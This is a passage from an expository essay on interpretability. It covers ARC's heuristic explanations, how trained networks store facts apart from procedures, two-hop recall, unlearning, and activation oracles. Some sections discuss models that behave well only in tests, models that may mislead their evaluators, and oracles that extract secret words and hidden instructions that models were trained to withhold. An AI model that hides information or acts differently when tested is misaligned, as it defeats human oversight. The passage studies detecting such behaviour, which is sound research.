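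"The model always behaves well" might still count as a fact about the data. In principle, someone could have chosen the inputs at random and removed all those that make the model misbehave. But we have to specify the model to state this fact, so it is about as complicated as the model itself, whereas the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up only a tiny part of the weights. ARC therefore wants to use the simplest facts about the data that, together with the network's computation, are enough to account for its performance. This preference for simpler facts replaces the line that Matolcsi thought ARC would have to draw.

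Some facts cannot be derived from anything simpler. If someone trains a network on the values of a randomly chosen function, the shortest description of the data is the values themselves, as with the invented addresses. The researcher argues that a dangerous model must plan and draw inferences as well as recall such values, and that how it plans and infers is a matter of computation.

This division also seems to deal with the direct network and its three tables. In the data, people's countries follow from their cities, so the simplest facts are the two smaller sets of entries, each person's city and each city's country. The network looks up each person's country separately, and the explanation has to describe that computation as it is. The explanation can then use a connection in the data without claiming that the network uses it.

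The reply also drops capacity allocation for the computation. ARC now imagines one explanation for the whole network, with roughly a trillion numbers if the network has a trillion weights. A separate program would use this explanation to answer typical questions about the network, and could run for longer when a question depended on unimportant details. Someone who asks a very specific question that takes n bits to state may have to supply up to n more bits of help.

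The problem of allocation remains for facts about the data, though. ARC hopes to learn roughly the same facts as the model by learning whatever it needs to predict the model's error. These would include facts about tools, such as that a calculator returns correct results. The researcher agrees with Matolcsi that if an AI builds another AI, people may be unable to tell whether the new one is safe, and ARC doesn't promise to solve that in advance.

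This is a much better answer to who decides what counts as a fact, because an author can no longer choose freely. But it doesn't give us the 500-bit explanation from the start of the section. The facts about the data are only part of what ARC needs, and the explanation of the computation may still be as large as the network. The answer is also untested. The researcher says ARC could test it fairly quickly, but only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

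### What ARC can explain so far

When Matolcsi left, ARC was studying small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. He said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several networks on different tasks of this kind. Since then, ARC has chosen a more general target. Eric Neyman (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, describes it as estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. If we average the outputs for n random inputs, then

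expected squared error = (variance of the output) / n

ARC wants to match this with an estimate that it derives from the network's structure. The explanation that guides the estimate can be as large as the network, up to a constant factor.

Knowing the structure of a problem can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10^-18, and random testing would need around 10^18 runs to find one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

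ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. Random testing would give an estimate of 1. In a mechanistic estimate, those 100 inputs count as 1 and all the others as 0 until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. This rule is meant for models that behave well only in tests. However, ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

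Neyman also gives an example of a detail that has no explanation. A network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, but only the first ten affect the output. By chance, it outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that only ten inputs matter. It should leave out the 49 per cent, because the program that makes the estimate can find that figure by trying all 1,024 combinations. Similarly, the account of the procedure could leave out the 10,000 addresses, but someone would still have to look them up.

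An explanation could simply contain the average it is supposed to help estimate. To prevent this, ARC requires it to help answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. In the most useful version of the plan, a program builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as training does. This would roughly double the cost, which Neyman considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

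ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network in which each layer feeds into the next, with random starting weights. The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and works out how each layer changes them. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, that this is substantially more efficient than testing on random inputs when the networks are wide. These networks have no world knowledge, so the method doesn't have to separate learned facts from the rest of the explanation.

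In a few studies, ARC has gone beyond random networks and artificial tasks, but it hasn't yet explained a network that learned a large body of facts. In late 2025, Neyman reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. ARC had already tried to estimate how often small language models produce rare outputs. According to Hilton, a method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than simple random testing, but not better than searching for inputs that produce the rare output.

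Michael Winer (2026) says in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC doesn't fully understand how to describe the structure that training adds to a network, even for a single non-trivial example. ARC has also spent very little time on real data. Still, he thinks the problem now consists of well-defined technical questions.

He defends treating facts about the world differently from facts about the model. Analysing a network cannot reveal how often people ask for help with homework or for advice about relationships, so someone has to measure this. Measuring is acceptable here because nothing has optimised the world to look good to us, except where someone has deliberately planted misleading data. Training, however, has optimised the model to look good, so the model may mislead us.

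In Winer's simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. We can estimate the centre from a sample of T inputs, then calculate the network's average output over the whole curve. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does if we instead run the network on all T inputs and average its outputs, but it is smaller by a constant factor. The centre is the only fact we have to take from the world in this example, whereas a language model might require billions.

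ARC's own expectations are modest. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. One of those goals is to explain models trained on real-world data by separating what they learned about the environment from their computational machinery. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than finding the behaviour. Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan roughly zero chance of working. These estimates concern a general method for explaining any network, and a simpler approach might be enough if trained networks store their facts separately from the procedures that use them.

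## Do trained networks keep facts apart from the procedures that use them?

We designed the combining network to store its addresses in one table and the procedure that reads them elsewhere. Training doesn't enforce this separation. It adjusts any weight that helps reduce the error, so the weights that store Mira Tolland's city could also help find her country.

A relative explanation can work even if the weights don't neatly separate facts from procedures. Suppose nobody can tell how a network finds Mira Tolland's city, but the city always shows up in its internal activity before later layers use it. We could then take the city as given and explain how those layers use it.

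### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model looks up a fact. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, prompts about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

They traced the lookup in outline. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's position. Five blocks of neurons then turn the full name into a pattern of activity from which a weighted sum can extract the sport. Attention in later layers carries the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. A stripped-down version of the lookup, built around the five blocks, gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

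The researchers couldn't explain what happens inside the five blocks. Predictions of the sport from the activity improved steadily from one block to the next. This was evidence against one idea they considered, that the early blocks scramble each name into a unique code and the later blocks look the code up, because then the sport should be unpredictable until the scrambling is over. Small networks that the team trained to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers were no easier to interpret. The team gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person.

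A list of the sports takes at most 1,500 × log2(3) = 2,377 bits, and the team found no account of the lookup simpler than such a list and came to suspect that none exists. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no rule whose intermediate steps could appear in the network. We would expect this from the counting arguments about random tables. But we can conclude less about the neurons themselves, because the five blocks contain about 50,000 of them and probably store many facts that the team didn't study.

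The researchers advise treating the lookup as a black box and studying how later layers use its output. This is the kind of relative explanation we want, since it takes the athletes' sports as given. They acknowledge the risk that the blocks add something besides the known facts, which is hard to rule out without understanding the blocks. They suggest checking how much of the model's performance on typical text the known facts can account for.

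### Where small networks put their facts

Researchers have since explained the lookup much better in networks small enough to analyse completely. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied single-layer transformers that learn random facts about N subjects. Each subject has one answer for each of R relations, such as birthplace or employer.

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the embedding of a subject can hold all R of its answers at once. It needs a length of only

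6 × R × log(N) + 1

so going from 10,000 subjects to 100 million roughly doubles the length. The block of neurons that follows doesn't have to store any facts. It only has to pick out the answer to the relation in the question.

Trained networks also had this structure, with each subject's embedding approximately a sum of patterns for its answers. The researchers froze the block of neurons and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a completely different set of facts. The frozen block answered questions about the new facts correctly without further training. In these networks, the embeddings hold the facts, and the block contains a procedure that works for any facts of the same kind.

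Storing the facts this way doesn't save space. Every subject needs its own embedding, and Ravfogel and colleagues put the total number of weights at about the same as in designs that store the facts in the block. "Pick out the answer to the question" describes the block briefly and accurately, but only for someone who already has the embeddings.

Other researchers have built networks with the opposite arrangement. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), the block of neurons stores the facts, and the researchers can construct it without training. A small transformer could use such blocks with more than 99 per cent accuracy, on a measure designed to show that the answers come from the block rather than from attention weights that have memorised them. The researchers first had to modify the transformer, for instance by removing the connections that let information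 bypass a layer. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) also constructs such blocks, and edits facts by treating the blocks as interchangeable modules.

A constructed block has an excellent relative explanation, because the list of facts and a fixed recipe determine all its weights. Training is the only known recipe for the blocks inside a large language model. *MLPs are Hebbians* analyzes only one-layer transformers and leaves pretrained models and two-step recall to later work.

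The two arrangements are also a reason not to assume that a particular part of a network always holds the facts. A large model can't simply store the facts about Mira Tolland in a single embedding, because her name consists of several tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same structure may form in intermediate layers instead. That would fit what the DeepMind team saw in Pythia, where the early layers assembled a name and produced a pattern from which the person's sport could be read.

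### One procedure for several capitals

If later layers use every looked-up fact in the same way, replacing one fact with another should produce the matching answer. In the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing Texas activity with California activity changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

To find the steps, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original neurons. A feature is a component of the network's activity that often has a recognisable meaning, such as a place or a type of answer. The team traced which features influenced which others, and grouped related ones by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

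Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to identify the state and the need for a capital separately, and then combine them.

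This is good evidence for a procedure that works across facts, but the procedure's range is narrower than "any place". When the researchers inserted features for places that weren't US states, some had to be inserted at greater strength before the answer changed. The second step is also a lookup, because the model can only answer "Sacramento" if its weights store California's capital. An explanation of the procedure has to take both sets of facts as given, as an explanation of the combining network does.

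According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. In both cases, people had interpreted the features by hand. *ADAG* is meant to automate this work by sorting the features into 64 clusters and having a language model describe them.

Much of the computation remains unexplained. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues add correction terms, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. They think a faithful description seems to require an overwhelmingly large graph of causes.

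The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is a further problem, and it doesn't seem to be unique to that prompt. When researchers asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route to "basketball" depended on Jordan, while another responded to the word "sport" by favouring sports in general. Similarly, the DeepMind team found that some attention heads in Pythia retrieved an athlete's sport even when the prompt asked about something else. So an answer can be the sum of several contributions, only some of which follow the procedure a researcher has described.

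### Keeping track of who believes what

The clearest case of separation involves facts the model has just read. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models short stories about two characters. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. Carla believes the cup contains coffee but doesn't know what is in the bottle.

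Prakash and colleagues studied three open models and report most of their results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights. They found that the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance and attaches to each drink the numbers of its character and object. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model uses their numbers to find that the answer is the second drink. It then goes back to that drink and fetches the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

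To test this, they used a second story with different drinks and the order reversed, so that Carla came first and had tea. They copied the model's activity at the last token of this story's prompt into the run on the first story, one layer at a time. Copying from layers after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activity contained the answer itself. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which isn't the answer in either story. The copied activity must have represented "the first drink", which is beer in the first story.

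Prakash and colleagues located the earlier steps in the same way. The characters' and objects' numbers appear at the words for those characters and objects in layers 20 to 34, and at the words for the drinks in layers 33 to 38. If a story says that one character can watch the other, the model creates another marker for this and looks back to it between layers 24 and 31. They couldn't establish exactly what this step retrieves, because several possibilities look the same with only two characters.

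An explanation of this behaviour can be short because the prompt supplies the drinks and the explanation doesn't need to name them. The claim is also easy to test against the numbers, since a model that passed the word "coffee" straight to the end of the prompt would never have answered "beer" in the second experiment.

However, the stories follow a fixed template, and the researchers used only examples that the model answered correctly. They report that the mechanism also appears with stories from another collection, BigToM. The explanation still depends on knowledge stored in the weights, because the model has to know from training what it means to observe someone. Since the story provides the drinks, the experiment can't show whether the model would treat facts stored in its weights the same way.

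### When two-step questions fail

If facts and procedures were fully separate, a model that knew two facts and could combine facts in general could also combine those two. We have already seen large models that knew each fact but still got many two-step questions wrong unless the prompt supplied the facts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found the same kind of failure in questions that span several languages. In up to 18 per cent of cases, models answered both parts correctly but got the whole question wrong.

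The failure often comes after the first step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the model correctly retrieved the middle answer, such as the city, but the later layers often didn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues mention a possible reason from other research, that the second step may come too late, after the activity has passed the layers that could have carried it out.

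If the combining network stores the countries in an early layer but doesn't retrieve Mira Tolland's city until a later one, it can answer "Which country is Vessin in?" and still fail to answer "Which country does Mira Tolland live in?" Each fact is stored in a particular layer, so some procedures that might need it can't use it.

Ravfogel and colleagues calculate what it costs to avoid this problem, using questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" They describe two designs that answer questions with k steps without writing anything down:

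- Each of k layers has its own block with room for all N × R facts.
- Each subject's embedding stores the answers to all possible questions about it, which number R^k.

With ten relations, the second design stores 100 answers per person for two-step questions and 1,000 for three-step questions. The two designs resemble the combining network and the direct network but are larger. The researchers also prove a lower limit on the size of any such network. This limit nearly matches the sizes of the two designs at the extremes, but leaves a gap for networks in between.

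A model that writes out each step avoids most of this overhead. It needs only one layer for any number of steps, because each written answer becomes the subject of the next lookup. The combining network also has little overhead, because its second step uses a different and much smaller table. The overhead is high when both steps have to look people up in the same large table.

The first of the two designs would also make the Vessin test unreliable. If two layers each hold a copy of a fact, someone who changes only one copy may get the new answer to a direct question and the old answer to a two-step question. The result would look as if the network didn't combine facts at all.

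Zhang and Chen show that the way a network learns a procedure can tie that procedure to particular facts. Their training text contained two-step questions, but none that passed through certain middle entities. In our example, the network would train on questions about residents of other cities and then answer questions about residents of Vessin. A standard transformer and two designs that run the same layers more than once answered almost none of these new questions.

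The networks the researchers built to feed the first result into a second pass can avoid this failure. They carry the middle answer forward as an ordinary token embedding, which resembles writing the word down and reading it again. When trained to predict only the final answer, two of the three versions answered the new questions almost perfectly. A network can therefore learn a procedure that works for every city, but a standard transformer had learned one that worked only for the middle entities it had practised on. These experiments used artificial text, so the failure may be less complete in models with far more varied training. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) concludes that models can answer such questions without written steps if they have a lot of training data.

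Some failures don't depend on where the weights store facts. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens of text, on a puzzle in seven short sentences. The puzzle gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were born in the same years as the first three, and then asked for a birth year. The transformers answered correctly about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Other types of network did no better than guessing.

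In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models likewise guessed when a prompt included distracting premises. A three-layer transformer that the researchers trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100 per cent accuracy. The prompts supplied every fact, so the models lacked a reliable procedure for combining them. The much larger models that almost always succeeded when the prompt supplied the facts evidently had such a procedure. Their failures when they had to recall the facts from memory are therefore better evidence that stored facts and procedures depend on each other.

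### Removing memorised text from the weights

All these experiments test what a network does with particular prompts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead tried to divide the network's weights, without first deciding which facts to look for.

One method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises when the weights move in a given direction. A passage that a model has memorised word for word depends on very precise weights, so small changes in some direction ruin it. Different memorised passages depend on different directions, so when curvature is averaged over a large amount of text, it is close to zero along each of these directions but stays high along those that many texts rely on.

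To use this, they write each grid of weights W as a sum of simple components:

W = sum over i and j of C_ij × u_i × v_jᵀ

average curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λ_i × μ_j

Here v_j is a pattern in the activity that enters the layer, and u_i is a pattern in the slopes of the error at the layer's output. The numbers μ_j and λ_i measure how strong these patterns are across ordinary text, and C_ij measures how much of the component is in the weights. The method keeps components in order of curvature, highest first, until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest.

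They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. They edited 3 of its 32 layers and kept 60 per cent of the curvature in the grids they changed. The edit cut the share of memorised training passages that the model could continue exactly from 99.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent. For a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell to 16.1 per cent. An earlier method, which needs examples of the text to remove, left 60 per cent of the quotations intact.

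The edit made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by about a quarter of a bit per token. Its effect on other tasks varied a great deal:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

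The second and third rows show something close to a separation between facts and the procedures that use them. The model could still find and use a fact given in the prompt, but was worse at recalling facts it had stored. It could also still reason logically, including on a test in an invented language whose rules it had to take from the prompt.

Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between facts and procedures. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model reasoned exactly as it had before the edit and correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

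Merullo and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that little else uses. The rotation method that a much smaller network uses for modular addition is an example of the second kind, and it is a procedure rather than a stored fact. The method Merullo and colleagues use separates widely shared parts of the weights from narrowly used ones, but the narrowly used parts can hold procedures as well as facts.

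Common facts also seem to be stored in the widely shared components that support general abilities. Most factual knowledge survived the edit, and accuracy tended to fall more on rarer facts. Accuracy on a country's largest city, for example, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. The frequency ranking came from an older model with different training data, so it is only approximate.

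Their experiment with images gives a cleaner result. They trained a network with 86 million weights to classify photographs, and gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels, which it could only memorise. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5 per cent of these random labels, down from 81.6 per cent. It gave the correct label for 66.5 per cent of the same images, up from 10.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had evidently learned to recognise the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had hidden this. Unlike these random labels, though, most facts in a language model don't contradict a general procedure.

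The division is less sharp in OLMo-2. In one layer, the flatter half of the components responded only 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The researchers also warn that further training might bring back what the edit suppressed. They needed some memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

### Models with a separate store of facts

Engineers can build a boundary between facts and procedures into a model, rather than look for one after training. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes language models that look facts up in a database while they write. The researchers annotated the whole training text and extracted 54.6 million facts from it. They also added four tokens to the model's vocabulary for requesting a fact and receiving the answer.

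The models have between 124 million and 355 million weights, about the size of the smaller versions of GPT-2. At 2 bits per weight, the largest could hold 710 million bits, or 13 bits for each fact in the database if it stored nothing else. That is enough to choose among about 8,000 possible values. A network this small could hardly store the whole database and still have capacity for language, so lookups could save a great deal of space. To measure their effect, the researchers also trained networks on the same text without lookups, and compared how well the networks predicted text and how accurate their facts were.

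With such a model, an explanation can take at least the facts in the database as given. ARC had great difficulty deciding what to take as given. Anyone can read the entry for Mira Tolland and correct it when she moves. The retrieved value also appears in the text, so a two-step question can become two single lookups. But the database only covers facts that the annotation picked out. Much of what people know about balloons would be hard to put into such entries and presumably stays in the weights. The weights may also hold some of the facts in the database, since nothing prevents a network from learning what appears in its input.

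*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) keeps the extra knowledge in weights but divides the weights into a base network and a large bank of memory blocks. The bank has four levels, with 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 blocks respectively. For each piece of text, the system fetches one block from each level. If every block had 100,000 weights, the bank would contain about 7 billion weights, and the model would use only 400,000 of them at a time.

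Training on a text changes only the blocks that the system fetches for it. A fourth-level block therefore changes 65,536 times less often than the base network, and the texts that change it resemble one another. This protects rare facts, which a normal network tends to forget as it trains on other things. First-level blocks train on far more varied text, so common knowledge dominates there. In the experiments, performance rose with every increase in the bank's total size, regardless of the block sizes at each level.

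This design sorts knowledge by how often it is needed, much as Merullo and colleagues' edit did in a model not built for the purpose. Rare facts can move out of the shared weights with little effect on anything else. Common facts are harder to move, perhaps because much of the model's other behaviour depends on them. The memory blocks are also less useful for explanation than a database. We can see which block the system fetched for Mira Tolland, but we can't read where she lives from its grid of numbers.

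### Counting the exceptions

For the combining network, the 500-bit procedure was a complete relative explanation because it worked for everyone. Trained models are less regular, so an accurate explanation must also describe when the procedure applies. We can judge how separate facts and procedures are by the length of that description.

Suppose a network like the combining network gets only about half of its country questions right. If its failures all concern certain cities, as they did when Zhang and Chen left some middle entities out of the practice questions, recording them takes one bit per city and adds 100 bits to the explanation. If the failures follow no pattern, recording them takes about one bit per person, or 10,000 bits, twenty times the length of the procedure. The same applies when a network uses a shortcut for some people and two steps for others, even if all its answers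 are correct.

Belief tracking in simple stories meets this standard best, since the same steps accounted for the tested cases and the facts came from the prompt. Answering questions from a source in the prompt probably belongs with it, because that ability survived an edit that damaged recall. For single facts recalled from memory, we can take the looked-up answer as given and explain how later layers use it, but nobody can explain the lookup itself. Two-step recall is much less regular. The network answers some questions by way of the middle answer, some without it and some both ways, and no one has found a short rule for predicting which. In arithmetic, it isn't clear what would count as a fact.

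A list of exceptions adds a lot to an explanation that has to work without the network. Someone who still has the network doesn't need the list, because they can run the network on a question about Mira Tolland to check whether the procedure applies to her.

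## Can an explanation put questions to the model it explains?

A model query is a step in an explanation that gets an answer by running the explained model or part of it. Running the network to check whether a procedure applies is one example. An explanation that uses queries takes the model M as given, so the shortest faithful one for the behaviour B has length K(B | M).

That length is tiny for every network, because the program can be the single instruction "run the model on the input", which has 26 characters and takes 182 bits in plain text. This instruction is perfectly faithful to the model but explains nothing. The theorem doesn't exclude it, because the theorem is about explanations that people can check without the model, and this one needs the model.

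A more informative explanation of the combining network is "ask for the person's city, then ask for that city's country". It takes about 500 bits, including details of how to put the questions. If we also count the cities and countries that come back as answers, the total is 67,339 bits, the same as for the network's own tables and procedure. The empty explanation gets back only the 40,000 bits of people's countries. It is shorter than the informative explanation whether or not we count the answers, so we need a restriction on the queries to exclude it.

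### Which queries to allow

We could allow only questions that are simpler than the one we want to explain. In the combining network, finding Mira Tolland's country takes two stored facts, while finding her city or Vessin's country takes only one. The number of facts is a better measure of simplicity than the length of the answer. If we used answer length, someone could replace the country question with sixteen yes-or-no questions, such as "Does Mira Tolland live in country 7?" Each answer would take only one bit, but together the questions would repeat the original one.

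This restriction also answers the objection that explaining a network by querying it is circular. The questions get simpler until each one asks for a single fact, and then they stop. The explanation takes those facts as given, as the earlier relative explanations do, and looks them up in the network instead of listing them.

The number of facts needed to answer a question depends on the network, though. Suppose the direct network also stores everyone's city. It finds Mira Tolland's country in one step, so asking for her city is no simpler than asking for her country. The network still answers the explanation's questions correctly, and the explanation gives the right country for all 10,000 people. But the explanation is false of this network, which never uses a person's city to find their country.

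We can expose the error by requiring the explanation to identify the component that supplies each answer while the network works on the original question. In the combining network, the city comes from the table of people and the country from the table of cities. Naming the whole network or its last layer wouldn't count, because both already output the final answer.

The explanation should also be refutable by an intervention such as the Vessin test. After Vessin's country is changed in the direct network, the explanation's two questions give the new country for Mira Tolland, but the network still gives the old one. A wrong prediction for one resident is enough to refute the explanation. "Run the model on the input" never fails such a test, because it repeats whatever the altered network outputs. An explanation therefore has to predict the effect before anyone runs the altered network on the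 original question.

With these restrictions, the 500-bit explanation holds for the combining network and fails for the direct one. It doesn't save any work on the original questions, since it takes two queries per person and the empty explanation takes one. Its advantage is that it predicts what will happen when someone changes a fact.

An explanation that queries the model still leaves most of the information in the model, and it becomes useless if the company that runs the model withdraws it. This hardly matters to an engineer who has the network and wants to correct Vessin's entry, but it matters much more to a regulator who wants a lasting record of how the model worked.

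### Labels that a language model can use

Researchers already use one model to help explain another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, describe a common way to label the features in a network's activity. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activity into components of which only a few are active at once, supplies the features. Researchers run the model on many texts and record where a feature is active. An automated method then proposes labels, such as "city names". Another language model, the simulator, reads a label and a text and predicts how active the feature will be at each token:

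score = correlation between the actual activity and the activity predicted from the label

The label with the highest score is chosen. Li and colleagues scored existing labels for Llama-3.1-8B and got an average correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. A correlation of that size accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in a feature's activity.

The label "city names" can be short because the simulator already knows that Tokyo and Paris are cities. If a feature of the combining network is active for residents of Vessin, the label "residents of Vessin" has only 19 characters, but a simulator that has never heard of these people can't use it. It would also need a list of which 100 of the 10,000 people live there, which takes about 800 bits. The score therefore measures how good an explanation is given the simulator's world knowledge. This is fair when the reader has the same knowledge,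 as most people do about Tokyo. But a label that uses terms from organic chemistry could get a high score and still mean nothing to most readers.

Even if every label were good, there would be too many to read. The autoencoders that Li and colleagues used have about 131,000 features for each layer, or roughly four million across all layers. At five words per label, reading them all would take 56 days without a break. Li and colleagues instead trained a model to write a label on request. They insert the feature's direction, a list of numbers, where the model would normally receive a word. After training on 0.8 per cent of the features, the model reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also trains a model to produce labels from the direction alone.

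A good score shows when a feature is active, but not whether the network uses it. The direct network could have a feature for Vessin that is active whenever Mira Tolland's name appears, and still find her country without using that feature.

### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words are a poor choice for such labels, because models and people divide up the world differently. In their view, researchers who find a neuron that roughly tracks sentiment should give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description could replace any new word, but argue that it would be as awkward as describing a house each time instead of saying "house", and that people couldn't combine it with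 other words as they do in "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues also see words as a guide to how much detail an explanation needs. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would almost never be useful. They think an exact account of a network is too detailed in the same way, because the world is too complex to describe concisely at that level. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar argument, but Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people should describe less of the network, in words they can reuse.

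To make such a word, researchers add it to the model's vocabulary and train its embedding, leaving every other weight unchanged. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, describes a word that the researchers trained on one-sentence answers. When they asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when they asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model named three ingredients, added "Repeat", and wrote little else. Asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also worked to some extent on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

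The researchers replace the new word with a description of it and check whether the model behaves the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. This test is much better than judging whether the description sounds right, because a false description can fail it. But the description "lack" passed even though it gave people no idea what answers it would produce, so a short description can be accurate for a model and still be useless to a human reader.

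The new word also holds much more information than its length suggests. If its embedding is 2,500 16-bit numbers, it holds 40,000 bits, and a reader needs the model to find out what they do. Asking the model to describe the word at length doesn't always make its meaning clear. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one description included a failure to understand the prompt, while another included cut-off sentences and random characters.

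But people can sometimes learn a machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

### Asking about a model's activity

LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about activity inside a model. Researchers first used it for narrow purposes, such as finding out what a chatbot's hidden instructions were. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider range of questions. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the recorded activity v to the oracle's own activity h at each placeholder:

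new activity = h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling gives v the same length as h. The million or so training examples included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withhold information. Some had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

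In another test, which closely resembles the invented population, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts about 100 invented people, each with six attributes, such as favourite food and country of origin. They ran each model on a sentence that gave only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle about that person. The oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent.

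The fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly. For facts that a model will output when asked, an ordinary question therefore works much better. But when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions, the same models did barely better than chance. A model's answer can depend on the wording of the question, so an explanation that relies on queries has to specify the wording and show that it works.

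A more serious worry is text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activity and then answers from its own knowledge. An oracle for the direct network could recover the name "Mira Tolland", recall that she lives in Vessin, and report Vessin as a step towards her country. The city would be correct, but the network would not have used it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this problem and introduced the test with invented people. Earlier oracles did not do significantly better than chance on that test.

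*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that, by its definitions, someone who reads a model's activity can outperform someone who reads only the transcript when the activity contains something the input doesn't reveal, such as a secret from fine-tuning. The secret-word results meet this condition.

Oracles also guess, and Karvonen and colleagues report that they often answer wrongly without expressing doubt. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence. The best method is to have the oracle score each possible answer, if an auditor can list them in advance. Otherwise, the best measure is the agreement among 20 sampled answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training conversations and giving the oracle activity from several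 layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task.

### Descriptions that have to reconstruct the activity

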